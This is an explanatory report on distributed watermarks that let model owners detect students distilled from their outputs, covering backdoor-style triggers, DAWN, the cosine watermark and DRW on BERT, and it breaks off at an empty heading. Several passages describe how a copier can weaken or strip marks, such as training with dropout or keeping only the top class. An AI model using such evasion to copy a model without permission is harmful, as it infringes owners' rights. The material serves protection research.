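# Distributed watermarks in neural network outputs: small query-dependent perturbations as evidence of model copying

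## What is a distributed watermark, and how does it differ from a secret trigger?

A distributed watermark is a pattern of very small changes that the owner of a machine-learning model makes to the model's answers. A secret key determines the pattern, and the changes look like noise to anyone without the key. A second model trained on many of these answers tends to learn the pattern too. The watermark doesn't prevent copying, but an owner who suspects that a rival product was trained on their model's answers can test it for the pattern and get evidence with a known chance of error.

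### Copying a model through its answers

Companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to machine learning models. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how a customer sends an input through a programming interface, usually for a fee per query, and gets an output back. The model stays on the seller's machines. Its value lies in its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, which the customer never sees.

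A customer who wants a competing model can do without them. It is enough to send a large number of queries, store the answers and train a new model to reproduce them. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation, and much of it is legitimate, since companies distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Without the owner's permission it goes by the name of model extraction. The model that gives the answers is the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. (Zhao and colleagues write "target" and "substitute" for the same pair, and other papers have "victim" and "surrogate".)

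A student can have a different architecture from its teacher and start training from random parameters, so the owner cannot detect copying by comparing the two models' parameters. Karim, Feigl and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* that any mark in the student must have come through the outputs it imitates.

Preventing extraction is also hard. In *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020) point out that a copier and an honest customer may send the same kinds of queries. The owner can round the probabilities, add noise or return less detail, but this also makes the product worse for honest customers. The fallback is watermarking, which is meant to make a copy recognisable if someone does extract the model.

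How much of a mark an output can carry depends on what the teacher returns. A classifier, which sorts inputs into fixed classes, can return a soft label, the full list of class probabilities (horse 0.80, dog 0.15, and so on), or a hard label, just the word "horse". If the owner raises 0.80 to 0.81, a customer who gets soft labels receives the change, but one who gets hard labels still sees only "horse". Karim and colleagues, whose 2026 method writes part of its mark into a classifier's scores, leave hard-label interfaces out of scope.

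A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one, appends it and repeats. The customer usually sees only the tokens drawn, which resemble a long run of hard labels. But the draw is random, and the owner can tilt it slightly. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, write out how a student learns from such text. For queries $q_i$ and teacher responses $r_i$, training minimises

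$$-\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\log P_S\big(r_i^{(t)}\mid q_i, r_i^{(<t)}\big),$$

where $r_i^{(t)}$ is the token at position $t$, $r_i^{(<t)}$ is everything before it in the response, and $P_S$ is the student's probability. In words, the student raises the probability of each token that the teacher chose, in the context where the teacher chose it. If a key has tilted those choices, the student trains on the tilt.

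Later the owner comes across a model, the suspect, that might be such a student but may well be innocent. With black-box access the owner can only send queries to the suspect and read its answers, which is normal when a competitor sells the suspect as a service. With open-weight access the owner can read the suspect's parameters and compute its exact token probabilities. Li, Maharana and Guo (2024), in *Not Just Change the Labels, Learn the Features*, assume an intermediate case in which the owner can obtain a suspect's class probabilities but perhaps not its parameters.

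### Trigger watermarks

A trigger watermark, the older way to mark a model through its behaviour, uses a few secret inputs for which the model gives prearranged answers. It adapts the backdoor attack, in which someone trains a model to misbehave on chosen inputs. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) used a backdoor to watermark an image classifier. They assigned each of 100 abstract images a random class, such as "automobile", and added the images to the training data. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the marked models gave the prearranged answer for all 100 images. An unmarked model matched 7% of them, roughly what guessing would give. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs barely changed, from 93.42% without the watermark to 93.81% with it.

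A trigger can also be a small addition to a normal picture. In *An Information Asymmetry Game for Trigger-based DNN Model Watermarking*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) added a 5×5-pixel square to the bottom-right corner of 1% of the training images and gave them all the same class label. Their model then assigned that class to about 90% of images with the square.

This works because neural networks have far more capacity than their task needs, so they can also memorise some arbitrary facts. It also works well against the theft that Adi and colleagues had in mind, where a buyer passes on the model file, because the copied file still contains the memorised facts. Models that had learned the triggers from the start of training kept most of them through four kinds of further training.

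Distillation is another matter, and Jia and colleagues show why with an example small enough to check by hand. A model receives two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, and should answer 1 if their sum exceeds 1 and 0 otherwise. The owner adds a trigger: if $x_2=-1$, the answer is always 1. The following teacher does both jobs:

$$\hat y=\sigma\big(R(x_1)+2R(x_2)-R(x_2+2)+1\big).$$

Here $R(z)$ is $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and $\sigma$ outputs 1 for a positive total and 0 for a negative one. For ordinary inputs the total is $x_1+x_2-1$, which is the right rule. For $x_2=-1$ the total is $x_1$, which is never negative, so the trigger works.

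Now a copier sends ordinary queries and trains a student with the same layout on the answers. For ordinary inputs, the student's total is $0.96x_1+1.08x_2-1$, very close to the right rule. At the trigger, $R(x_2)$ is 0 and the total is at most $0.96-1=-0.04$, so the student answers 0. It learned the task but not the trigger, because queries between 0 and 1 gave it no information about what happens at −1.

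The same thing happens in real networks. In Jia and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a conventionally marked teacher gave the planned answer on 99.98% of its triggers, but the student did so on only 0.31%. Their accuracy on ordinary digits was nearly the same, at 99.03% for the teacher and 98.79% for the student. Across all the datasets, an average of 5.77% of conventional triggers survived extraction, in many cases too few to support a claim of ownership.

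Li and colleagues' results suggest that secret triggers mostly fail to transfer to a student even when they look normal. Their baseline assigned wrong classes to 100 random photographs from the CIFAR-10 training data. A student trained on soft labels for other photographs reproduced 0% of the wrong answers, and one trained on hard labels reproduced 4%. The teacher's answers about other horses and ships do not imply that it classifies one particular horse as a ship.

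Jia and colleagues propose entangled watermarks as a remedy. They train the teacher to recognise its triggers by the same internal features it uses for ordinary inputs, so a student that learns those features also learns some of the triggers. With this method, an average of 38.39% of the triggers carried over to the student, and accuracy fell by 0.81 percentage points.

Li and colleagues get more triggers to pass to a student by choosing ones that already resemble the wrong class, such as a horse with the colouring of a dog. On CIFAR-10, 74% of these passed to a student trained on soft labels and 56% to one trained on hard labels. On the harder, hundred-class CIFAR-100, the hard-label figure was only 9%, though that student was only about 15% accurate and so posed little threat to the owner. Triggers can therefore pass to a student to the extent that they are connected to the rest of what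 the model has learned.

### DAWN, the borderline case

Another way to get triggers into a student is to take them from the copier's own queries. *DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) leaves the teacher unchanged and places a filter between it and the customer. The filter returns a wrong answer to a tiny share of queries. If the customer trains a student on the answers, the student memorises the wrong ones.

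For each query $x$ the filter computes a keyed hash, a function that turns the query and the secret key $K_w$ into 256 bits that look random but are always the same for the same query. It reads the first 128 bits as a number and alters the answer if

$$\mathrm{HMAC}(K_w,x)[0,127] < r_w\times 2^{128},$$

where $r_w$ is the share of queries that the owner wants to alter. The other 128 bits determine how the filter shuffles the highest class probabilities, so that a wrong class comes out on top. Since everything follows from query and key, a customer who repeats a query gets the same wrong answer again and cannot expose the scheme by asking twice.

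Nearly identical pictures have unrelated hashes, so a suspicious customer could still submit two of them and discard both if the answers differ. Szyller and colleagues therefore suggest hashing a coarse internal summary of the picture instead of its exact pixels. In their MNIST test, the alteration survived small disturbances of the input at least 85% of the time.

The share $r_w$ can be very low. For six image classifiers and published extraction attacks of roughly 25,000 to 160,000 queries, the calculated number of altered answers was between 27 and 109, always under 0.5% of the total. An honest customer gets between one deliberate error in about 235 queries and one in about 3,700. Student models built with those attacks reproduced between 71% and 100% of the altered answers.

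This is a large improvement on triggers that nobody queries, but the mark is still a few memorised mistakes, and a copier can train in ways that discourage memorising. Szyller and colleagues planted 250 altered answers in the training data of a small CIFAR-10 student and trained it with dropout, a routine technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. In one run with dropout, the student reproduced 25% of the altered answers and reached 77% accuracy on its task. Without dropout, it reproduced 92% and reached 79% accuracy. They argue that reproducing 25% of such a large set can still support a claim of copying if the test tolerates more misses.

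DAWN also gives some paying customers answers that the owner knows are wrong, whatever the value of $r_w$. In a service for reading medical images, even one wrong answer in 3,700 might be hard to defend.

### A working definition

A distributed watermark goes the other way. It alters a great many answers, each so slightly that the answer remains as good as before. For class probabilities one can write the served answer, roughly, as

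$$\hat q(x)=q(x)+\varepsilon\,a_K(x),$$

where $q(x)$ is the teacher's original list of probabilities for the query $x$, $a_K(x)$ is a list of adjustments that the key $K$ fixes for that query and that sum to zero, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number, the strength of the mark. An output scheme counts here as a distributed watermark if it meets three conditions:

1. The change to each answer is small.
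2. The change depends on both the query and the key.
3. The changes are spread over typical queries, the ones that customers and copiers send anyway.

The second condition excludes, for example, a teacher that adds 0.01 to the probability of "cat" in every answer. A model that wasn't copied from the teacher might have the same bias by chance, and a copier who noticed the bias could subtract it. When the direction of the change varies from query to query by a secret rule, a match over thousands of queries is hard to explain as coincidence, and the copier does not know what to subtract.

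A trigger watermark fails the conditions on size and spread. DAWN fully meets the second condition, query dependence, but it replaces the whole answer to the queries it alters and leaves the answers to more than 99% of queries unchanged. The cosine watermark in *Cosine Model Watermarking Against Ensemble Distillation* (Charette, Chu and colleagues, 2022) meets all three conditions by adding a faint periodic signal to every list of probabilities.

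For text, the watermark makes a small change to the probabilities from which the model draws a token, because the token itself cannot be slightly different. The change shows only as a statistical tendency over many draws.

Watermarks can also be distributed to different degrees. *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (2026) argues that existing text methods spread the mark more densely than an ownership test needs, and proposes altering the teacher's choices in fewer places. The result is still a distributed watermark in the sense used here, as long as ordinary queries regularly reach those places.

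### Other names and neighbouring methods

The literature has no settled names for these methods. Karim and colleagues use "distillation watermarks", while Ma and colleagues use both "API watermarking" and "output watermarking". These terms are loose. Ma and colleagues' own scheme marks the teacher's outputs in order to plant a trigger in the student. A second language model rewrites the teacher's reasoning to include an association of the form "trigger = target", and the owner later tests whether the student has learned it.

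Work on text often calls a watermark radioactive, which according to *TextSeal* (2026) means that a model trained on watermarked data inherits a detectable bias in its choice of tokens. A text watermark without this property can still show that a particular essay came from a machine.

The word "fingerprinting" causes the most confusion. *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* applies it to teachers that alter their outputs, while *Deep Intellectual Property Protection*, a survey by Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), applies it to methods that alter nothing. In the survey's sense, the owner looks for inputs near the boundary between two classes, where the teacher's answers are unusual, and checks whether the suspect model gives the same answers. A good set of such inputs gets the same answers from copies and different answers from independently trained models. This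 leaves customers' answers unchanged, but the owner has to rely on whatever peculiarities the teacher happens to have. From here on, this report uses "fingerprinting" in the survey's sense.

A watermark can also be written into the parameters. During training, the owner adds a penalty that pushes a chosen group of parameters $\theta_w$ until the signs of $\mathbf{K}\theta_w$, the product of a secret matrix and those parameters, match a chosen string of bits. To verify the mark, the owner needs the suspect's parameters and repeats the multiplication. This can identify a stolen file but not a student model, because the student's parameters come from a separate training run without the penalty.

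### Four demands that pull against each other

An owner wants four things from a distributed watermark. The marked answers should match the unmarked ones in accuracy, quality and variety, a property called fidelity. (Zhao and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean how closely a copy matches its original.) Students trained on the marked answers should inherit the mark. The test should find the mark in students that have it, and should almost never flag a model that wasn't trained on the marked answers.

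Ma and colleagues put similar demands into formulas. Let $\mathcal V(M)=1$ mean that the test flags model $M$, and let $S_{\mathcal R}$ and $S_{\text{clean}}$ be students trained on marked and unmarked answers from the same teacher. They require

$$\Pr[\mathcal V(S_{\mathcal R})=1]\ge 1-\epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[\mathcal V(S_{\text{clean}})=1]\le\epsilon,$$

and further that marking should lower the accuracy of the teacher, and of the student, by no more than $\epsilon$. (This $\epsilon$ is a tolerance and has nothing to do with the strength $\varepsilon$ above.) Inheritance and detection sit together in the first inequality, since a test can only succeed if there is something in the student to find. The demand on the student's accuracy may look generous towards a copier. But a mark that spoiled the student would be a different defence, which Ma and colleagues treat separately as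 anti-distillation.

In practice, an owner is unlikely to use a single tolerance for everything, though doing so is convenient in theory. Losing one point of accuracy may be acceptable, but a test that accuses one innocent company in a hundred probably is not, especially if the owner runs it on every competitor in the market.

The second inequality covers only one kind of innocent model, a student of the same teacher that learned from unmarked answers, but most competitors will have trained on something else. *Watermark Basins* (2026) uses a broader assumption of innocence, which is that the suspect's outputs contain no information about the key on the range of questions under test. To test this, the owner compares the real key's score with the scores of decoy keys, generated by the same random procedure but never used. If the suspect is innocent, the real key's score should not stand out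 among them.

The definition implies two trade-offs. A larger $\varepsilon$ makes the watermark easier for the student to inherit and easier to detect, but it moves every answer further from the original. At a fixed strength, a lower detection threshold catches more students but also falsely flags more innocent models. The owner can ease these trade-offs by querying a suspect many times and adding up the results, whereas a test of whether one short text is machine-generated has only that text to work with. *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* uses this difference to argue for sparser marks, because a signal too weak to detect in any single answer can still be detected in the total.

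## How can a classifier's probabilities carry a hidden periodic signal?

Charette and colleagues' cosine watermark (CosWM) is a simple example of a distributed watermark in a classifier because a single formula generates the whole pattern. If the owner sorts a thousand photographs of aeroplanes in an order that only the owner can compute, then plots the probability of "aeroplane" that the model returns for each one, the points form a regular wave if the model is marked and scatter if it isn't. Anyone who sorts the photographs in a different order sees only scatter, even with a marked model.

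### The key and the wave

The key has three parts, $K=(i^*,f_w,\mathbf v)$. The target class $i^*$ is the class whose probability will carry the wave, here "aeroplane". The frequency $f_w$ sets how rapidly the wave oscillates. The direction $\mathbf v$ is a list of random numbers, one for each number in the input, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 numbers (32×32 pixels in three colours), so $\mathbf v$ has 3,072 entries.

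When a query $x$ arrives, the owner's system first reduces it to one number, its projection:

$$p(x)=\mathbf v^{\top}x=\sum_j v_j x_j .$$

This gives every picture a position on a line. Unlike DAWN's hashes, the projections of two nearly identical pictures are close together. The system then computes a cosine at that position. The target class gets $\cos(f_w\,p(x))$ and all the other classes get its negative, $\cos(f_w\,p(x)+\pi)=-\cos(f_w\,p(x))$. At $f_w=30$, the value used in most of the experiments, the cosine repeats each time the projection increases by $2\pi/30\approx 0.21$. Two pictures whose projections differ by half that amount get opposite adjustments.

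Finally the system adds the cosine to the teacher's original probabilities $q_i$. With $m$ classes and strength $\varepsilon$, the customer receives

$$\hat q_{i^*}=\frac{q_{i^*}+\varepsilon\,(1+\cos(f_w p(x)))}{1+2\varepsilon},\qquad
\hat q_i=\frac{q_i+\dfrac{\varepsilon\,(1-\cos(f_w p(x)))}{m-1}}{1+2\varepsilon}\quad (i\neq i^*).$$

The 1 inside each bracket keeps the added amounts from going below zero. The target class gains $\varepsilon(1+\cos)$ and the other $m-1$ classes share $\varepsilon(1-\cos)$ equally, so the additions total $2\varepsilon$ for any picture. Dividing by $1+2\varepsilon$ brings the sum back to 1, and the outputs remain valid probabilities.

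Suppose there are two classes, the teacher's original probability for the target is 0.70, and $\varepsilon=0.05$. At the bottom of the wave, the cosine is −1, nothing is added to the target's probability, and the customer sees $0.70/1.10=0.636$. At the top, the cosine is 1 and the customer sees $0.80/1.10=0.727$. For other pictures with an original probability of 0.70, the customer sees a value between these two that depends on the picture's projection. The predicted class stays the same, because with two classes it can change only if the original probability is within $\varepsilon$ of 0.5.

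The midpoint of that range is 0.682, not 0.70, because the formula adds a wave and also moves every probability towards the middle. On average, it turns $q$ into $(q+\varepsilon)/(1+2\varepsilon)$. With two classes, this shrinks the distance from 0.5 by a factor of 1.1, here from 0.20 to 0.182, so a marked model looks a little less confident than it is.

With more classes, the effect is uneven. If a ten-class model is certain that a picture shows a ship, the original probability of "aeroplane" is 0, but the customer sees a value between 0 and 0.091. Each of the other wrong classes gets at most 0.010. A copier who averaged the leftover probabilities over many answers might well notice that one class gets more than the others, and guess $i^*$. The copier would still not know the frequency or the 3,072 entries of $\mathbf v$.

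Charette and colleagues train the teacher with the formula in place, because they cannot bound the loss of accuracy from adding the wave to a finished model. The training loss for a picture with true class $t$ is $-\log\hat q_t$ instead of $-\log q_t$. For any value of the cosine, this loss falls as the network's own probability $q_t$ rises, so training drives $q_t$ towards 1 and does not cancel the wave. For confidently recognised aeroplanes, the served probability then follows an almost clean cosine between 0.909 and 1. Because the formula applies to every answer, the wave also appears for pictures that the teacher never saw in training.

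### Finding the wave again

To test a suspect model, the owner sends it pictures that the presumed copier once submitted as queries, which are easy to keep on file. For each picture, the owner records the suspect's probability for the target class and computes the projection using $\mathbf v$. Sorting the answers by projection puts them in the secret order. The owner then drops the low-confidence answers, where the wave is harder to see. Charette and colleagues found that dropping the lowest quarter works well for a student of one teacher, and dropping the lower half works better when the student learned from several.

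What remains is a set of points $(p_l,q_l)$ with uneven gaps, since the pictures fall wherever their pixels put them. Astronomers have the same difficulty when clouds and daylight dictate when they can observe a star. Their standard tool is the Lomb-Scargle periodogram, which VanderPlas (2017), in *Understanding the Lomb-Scargle Periodogram*, explains as a series of curve fits. For each trial frequency $f$ one fits the best possible wave,

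$$s(p)=\alpha+\beta\cos(f p+\gamma),$$

and measures the squared error that is left, $\chi_f^2=\sum_l (q_l-s(p_l))^2$. One compares this with $\chi_0^2$, the squared error left by the best flat line. The periodogram is half the improvement:

$$P(f)=\tfrac12\left[\chi_0^2-\chi_f^2\right].$$

If the answers really do oscillate at frequency $f$, the wave fits much better than the flat line and $P(f)$ has a peak there.

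Uneven gaps between measurements help reveal a fast cycle. VanderPlas gives the example of a star whose brightness was measured 280 times over five and a half years, about once a week. A periodogram of those measurements recovers a cycle of 2.58 hours. Measurements at irregular times cover every stage of the cycle, and only the right period arranges them into a consistent curve. Similarly, a few hundred pictures can reveal a wave that goes through many cycles between one picture and the next.

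VanderPlas also warns that the simplest version of the method can miss a real cycle if the faintest observations are missing. That version first subtracts the average of the data, which is too high without those observations. An owner who discards low-confidence answers removes the low points in the same way. The fit above avoids this problem by including the constant $\alpha$, which refits the middle of the wave at each frequency instead of fixing it at the sample average.

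To turn the curve into a single score, Charette and colleagues average $P(f)$ over a narrow window around the secret frequency and divide by its average over all the other frequencies up to some maximum:

$$P_{\mathrm{snr}}=\frac{P_{\mathrm{signal}}}{P_{\mathrm{noise}}}.$$

This is the signal-to-noise ratio. A rough calculation shows what it depends on. A wave of amplitude $A$ in $L$ answers improves the fit by about $LA^2/2$, so it adds $LA^2/4$ to the periodogram. Random scatter with variance $\sigma^2$ adds about $\sigma^2$ at every frequency, however many answers there are. At the peak, the ratio is therefore roughly

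$$1+\frac{LA^2}{4\sigma^2}.$$

If the scatter is as large as the wave, 100 answers give a ratio of about 26, even though the wave would be hard to spot by eye.

### What a wrong key shows

In Charette and colleagues' case study, the teacher had $\varepsilon=0.05$, a frequency of 30 and class 0 as its target, and its accuracy stayed within 1% of the unmarked model's. They plotted both models' outputs for 1,000 training images of the target class against the keyed projection. The teacher's outputs followed an almost perfect cosine, the student's stayed close to it, and the student's periodogram had a tall peak at 30. When they repeated the analysis with the same frequency and target class but a different random direction $\mathbf v'$, the wave disappeared from both models' plots, and so did the peak.

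This happens because two random directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles. A picture's position along $\mathbf v'$ therefore gives hardly any information about its position along $\mathbf v$, and certainly doesn't determine it to within a fraction of 0.21. Pictures that are neighbours along $\mathbf v'$ come from all parts of the real wave, so there is no periodic pattern for a cosine to fit, and $\chi_f^2$ stays close to $\chi_0^2$.

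Even without a watermark, the power at the secret frequency won't exactly match the power at other frequencies, because a wave with an adjustable height and phase can always fit a little of the noise. For Gaussian noise, the periodogram follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, according to *Estimating Unknown Cycles in Geophysical data* (2019). This distribution is the same at every frequency, so for a wrong key or an innocent model, the ratio of power at the secret frequency to power elsewhere hovers around 1, with an occasional higher value by chance. Real classifier outputs are not Gaussian, because many of them are close to 0 or 1, and VanderPlas cautions that the standard guarantees hold only for independent, evenly spread noise. An owner would do better to measure how high innocent models score than to rely on the formula.

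For the same reason, several owners can mark their models independently. They can even use the same target class and frequency if each draws a different $\mathbf v$, because a wave along one direction appears as noise along another.

### Why a faithful student must carry the wave

Charette and colleagues also give a theorem that connects the wave to the student's success in imitating. Let $L_{se}=\sum_l(\hat q_l-q_l)^2$ be the total squared difference between the teacher's and the student's probabilities for the target class, over the pictures in the test. For one teacher whose answers form a clean wave, the student's periodogram satisfies

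$$P(f_w)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\left[\chi_0^2-L_{se}\right],$$

where $\chi_0^2$ is the total variation in the student's answers. In words, the wave accounts for all of that variation except, at most, the imitation error. A student with a small training loss has a small $L_{se}$, so its answers must show the wave.

The teacher's own wave is one of the curves the periodogram could fit to the student's answers, and its error is exactly $L_{se}$. The best-fitting curve can't have a larger error, so $\chi_{f_w}^2\le L_{se}$. Substituting this into the definition of $P$ gives the bound.

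With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the wave has an amplitude of $0.05/1.10\approx0.045$ and a root-mean-square size, a kind of typical height, of 0.032. A student with no trace of the wave has a typical error of at least 0.032 on the test pictures. A student with a smaller typical error must therefore have picked up some of the wave, but the theorem guarantees nothing about a student with a larger one.

Charette and colleagues conclude that a student can weaken the mark only by giving up performance. This goes further than the theorem, which is about copying the teacher's exact probabilities, not getting the right class. A student that gave every aeroplane a 0.95 probability of being an aeroplane would classify them all correctly, but its probabilities for them would contain no wave. Whether a real student behaves this way depends on how it trains.

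The full theorem also covers students that learn from the average of $N$ teachers, of which only the first has a mark. Its lower bound replaces the neglected fitting error with

$$\tau_2=\frac{1}{N^2}\chi^2_{f}(\hat D)+\Big(\frac{N-1}{N}\Big)^2\chi^2_{f}(\widetilde D),$$

where $\hat D$ stands for the marked teacher's answers and $\widetilde D$ for the average answers of the others. Here the published proof has a gap. It splits errors into parts and adds up the squares, as if $(a+b)^2$ could never exceed $a^2+b^2$. Two errors of 0.1 in the same direction give a squared error of 0.04, not 0.02. The bound that does follow is weaker, and of little use once several unmarked teachers contribute. The case of a single teacher with a clean wave doesn't need this step and stands. For several teachers, the support comes from the experiments.

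### Averaging several teachers

A copier may use ensemble distillation, which means querying several competing services, averaging their probabilities and training a student model on the result. This usually produces a better student, and it makes trigger watermarks less likely to survive. If one of eight services returns a planted wrong class, the other seven outweigh it in the average, and the student learns the right class.

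A wave behaves differently because averaging is a linear operation. The averaged probability for the target class is

$$\bar q=\frac1N\Big(\hat q+\sum_{i=2}^{N}R_i\Big),$$

where $R_i$ is the answer of the $i$-th unmarked teacher. The other answers vary from picture to picture, but not in step with the secret cosine, so they neither add to the wave nor cancel it. Its amplitude simply becomes $1/N$ of what it was. With eight teachers and $\varepsilon=0.05$, 0.045 falls to 0.0057. That is far too small to notice in any one answer, but it has the same frequency and direction as before.

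The cost of a smaller wave is a larger test. By the rough formula above, dividing the amplitude by 8 divides the wave's power by 64. If the scatter stays as it was, the ratio of 26 from 100 answers drops to 1.4, and 1,000 answers bring it back to about 5. Charette and colleagues' experience was similar: about 100 pairs of query and answer were enough to detect a single marked teacher reliably, and about 1,000 for an ensemble of eight. (They give these as working figures, without a rate of false alarms.)

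Their main experiment used CIFAR-10 and ResNet18, a common image classifier of modest size. They split the 50,000 training images in half, one half for teachers and the other for students. They trained ten marked teachers that differed only in their direction $\mathbf v$, then grouped each with 0, 1, 3 or 7 unmarked teachers and trained ten students on each group's average answers. The task for each marked teacher was to find its ten students among 110 suspect models. The other 100 were the 90 students of the other nine marked teachers and ten models trained on the true labels.

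Each method ranked the 110 suspects by its own score. Charette and colleagues graded the rankings by mean average precision, which is 1 if the ten real students always take the top ten places and falls as other models rank above any of them. They compared their method with DAWN, which altered between 0.05% and 0.5% of answers, and Fingerprinting, which leaves the teacher's answers unaltered. All the marked teachers had to stay within 1% of the unmarked teachers' average accuracy.

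With one or two teachers, the best settings of CosWM and DAWN did about equally well, and both did much better than Fingerprinting. With four and eight teachers, CosWM was clearly ahead of both, though it needed a larger $\varepsilon$ as the group grew. The order was the same on FMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and when each teacher had its own mark. With separate marks, CosWM and DAWN were level for two teachers and CosWM led for four, six and eight, which supports the idea that waves along different directions don't interfere.

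So the advantage over DAWN applies only to ensembles. An owner who expects copiers to use only one service can detect copying about equally well with either method.

In another experiment, the students trained on an equal mixture of the ensemble's answers and the true labels, which contain no wave. Detection was still very good with one, two and four teachers, but with eight it required a stronger watermark that reduced accuracy noticeably more.

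Charette and colleagues also varied the frequency from 0.01 to $10^8$ at a strength of 0.2. Frequencies between 30 and $10^6$ all worked, generally with ratios above 5 for up to four teachers. Very low frequencies fail because all images get nearly the same adjustment. At 0.01, a full cycle is 628 units long, and no CIFAR-10 image can project beyond 55 in either direction.

The success at $10^6$ is more surprising. At that frequency, changing one colour value in a photograph by a single brightness level typically moves the cosine through about eleven cycles. A student can hardly have learned such a rapid wave as a general rule. It more likely memorised the altered probabilities of individual training pictures, which the test found because it used the same pictures. If so, detection at very high frequencies depends on the owner having the copier's queries.

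### From pixels to words: DRW

CosWM needs numerical input. *Distillation-Resistant Watermarking for Model Protection in NLP* (Zhao, Li and Wang, 2022) adapts it to text classifiers and calls the result DRW. DRW keeps the cosine formula and the periodogram but changes three other parts of the method.

The first is the projection, which gives words random positions on a line because they have no natural ones. The owner draws a secret table $\mathbf M$ with a row of $n$ random numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a token's row with a secret vector $\mathbf v_k$ gives the token a value, and these values follow a bell curve with variance of about $n/3$. Replacing each value with its percentile on that curve spreads the tokens evenly between 0 and 1. The result, $g(\mathbf v_k,x,\mathbf M)$, replaces $p(x)$ in the cosine. At the frequency of 16 that Zhao and colleagues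 chose, the cosine completes about two and a half cycles between 0 and 1.

For tasks that label each word, $x$ is the word's own token. For tasks that label a whole sentence, DRW hashes only the second token, so all sentences with the same second token get the same adjustment. This fairly coarse choice probably makes the pattern easy to learn, because the student only needs to pick up a slight bias for each token. It might also make the pattern easier to find for a copier who thinks of comparing answers by second token.

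DRW then adds a second secret vector, $\mathbf v_s$, which gives each token another number between 0 and 1. The owner marks an answer only if this number is at most $\tau$, and otherwise returns the original probabilities. Lowering $\tau$ therefore marks fewer queries, which limits the damage to accuracy. The experiments used $\tau=0.5$.

The last change makes the method work for hard labels. An ordinary hard label hides the wave, so DRW draws the label at random according to the marked probabilities. In the earlier example with an original probability of 0.70, about 64 of 100 customers at the bottom of the wave get the target class, compared with about 73 of 100 at the top. A single label doesn't reveal the wave, but the student trains on thousands of them and learns the averages. Random draws sometimes return a less likely class even without a mark, but the total loss stayed under 5% for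 the four tasks below.

Unlike CosWM, DRW works on a finished model without retraining it. Its main experiments used a watermark strength of $\varepsilon=0.2$, four times that of CosWM's case study. At this strength, an original probability of 0.70 in a two-class task would swing between 0.50 and 0.79, so the watermark is no longer faint. In one task, detection was no longer perfect when $\varepsilon$ fell below 0.12.

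### How clearly DRW separates copies from innocent models

Zhao and colleagues tested DRW on BERT, a 110-million-parameter language model, which they trained separately for each of four tasks. In part-of-speech tagging, the model assigns each word in a news article one of 47 grammatical labels. In named entity recognition, it marks the names of people, places and organisations, using nine labels. In SST-2, it classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and in MRPC, it judges whether two sentences mean the same thing. For each task, the copier sent half of the training data as queries and trained a new model on the answers.

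There were ten copies per task and twenty innocent models. Ten of the innocent models had trained on the true labels, and the other ten were students of the same teacher without its watermark. The table gives the lowest and highest signal-to-noise ratio in each group, rounded to one decimal.

| Task | Innocent, soft labels | Copies, soft labels | Innocent, hard labels | Copies, hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
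| SST-2 | 0.0–4.8 | 18.8–25.8 | 0.0–4.2 | 16.4–22.8 |
| MRPC | 0.1–2.6 | 17.8–24.3 | 0.0–3.7 | 16.7–21.8 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.0–2.3 | 20.6–28.7 | 0.2–2.9 | 16.2–25.7 |
| Named entities | 0.1–4.2 | 17.3–25.2 | 0.2–4.2 | 16.2–25.5 |

Every innocent model scored below 5 and every copy scored at least 16, so any threshold between those scores would have classified them all correctly. Hard labels lowered the copies' scores only slightly. But the table covers only twenty innocent models per task, too few to show how often false alarms would occur among a much larger number.

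For comparison, Zhao and colleagues adapted DeepJudge, a method that needs no watermark. According to the tutorial slides *Watermarking for Large Language Models*, DeepJudge computes several measures of how similar two models are and combines them by vote to decide whether one is a copy. The adapted version used only the distance between the two models' output probabilities. It separated copies from innocent models perfectly on SST-2 and MRPC. Its mean average precision was lower on part-of-speech tagging (0.54 with soft labels and 0.48 with hard labels) and named entity recognition (0.84 and 0.40). DRW scored 1.00 in every case. In the adapted version's worst case, the copies' distances from the teacher ranged from 0.011 to 0.052 and the innocent models' from 0.009 to 0.274, so some innocent models were as close to the teacher as the copies.

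The comparison is somewhat unfair to DeepJudge. Half of the "innocent" models had learned from the same teacher, but without the watermark, so a method that measures similarity should find them similar. DRW gave even these models low scores, which shows that it responds to the watermark and not to general similarity.

Zhao and colleagues ran further tests, all on named entities, to check whether the student had only memorised its training queries. The peak was still there when they probed a copy with the half of the data that it had not used as queries, and when the copier trained RoBERTa, a different language model, on BERT's answers. Generalising to unseen sentences is easier than the generalisation CosWM would need for new photographs, because unseen sentences contain mostly familiar words and the adjustment depends on the word alone.

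The signal's strength also depends on the target class. In part-of-speech tagging, it was strongest for singular proper nouns, which make up 14% of all tokens and include many different words. It was weak for determiners because there are only a few, such as "the" and "a", which give too few points to trace a wave.

Zhao and colleagues report that DRW's mark fades if marked answers are only a small part of the student's training data, or if the copier makes few queries. A copier who receives soft labels can also remove the wave by keeping only the most likely class from each. The same method works against CosWM. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend serving randomly drawn hard labels, which contain no probabilities to discard. If the service makes a fresh draw each time, a copier could still send the same query several times and keep the most frequent label, but would have to pay for each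 repeat.

### A re-test on a hundred classes

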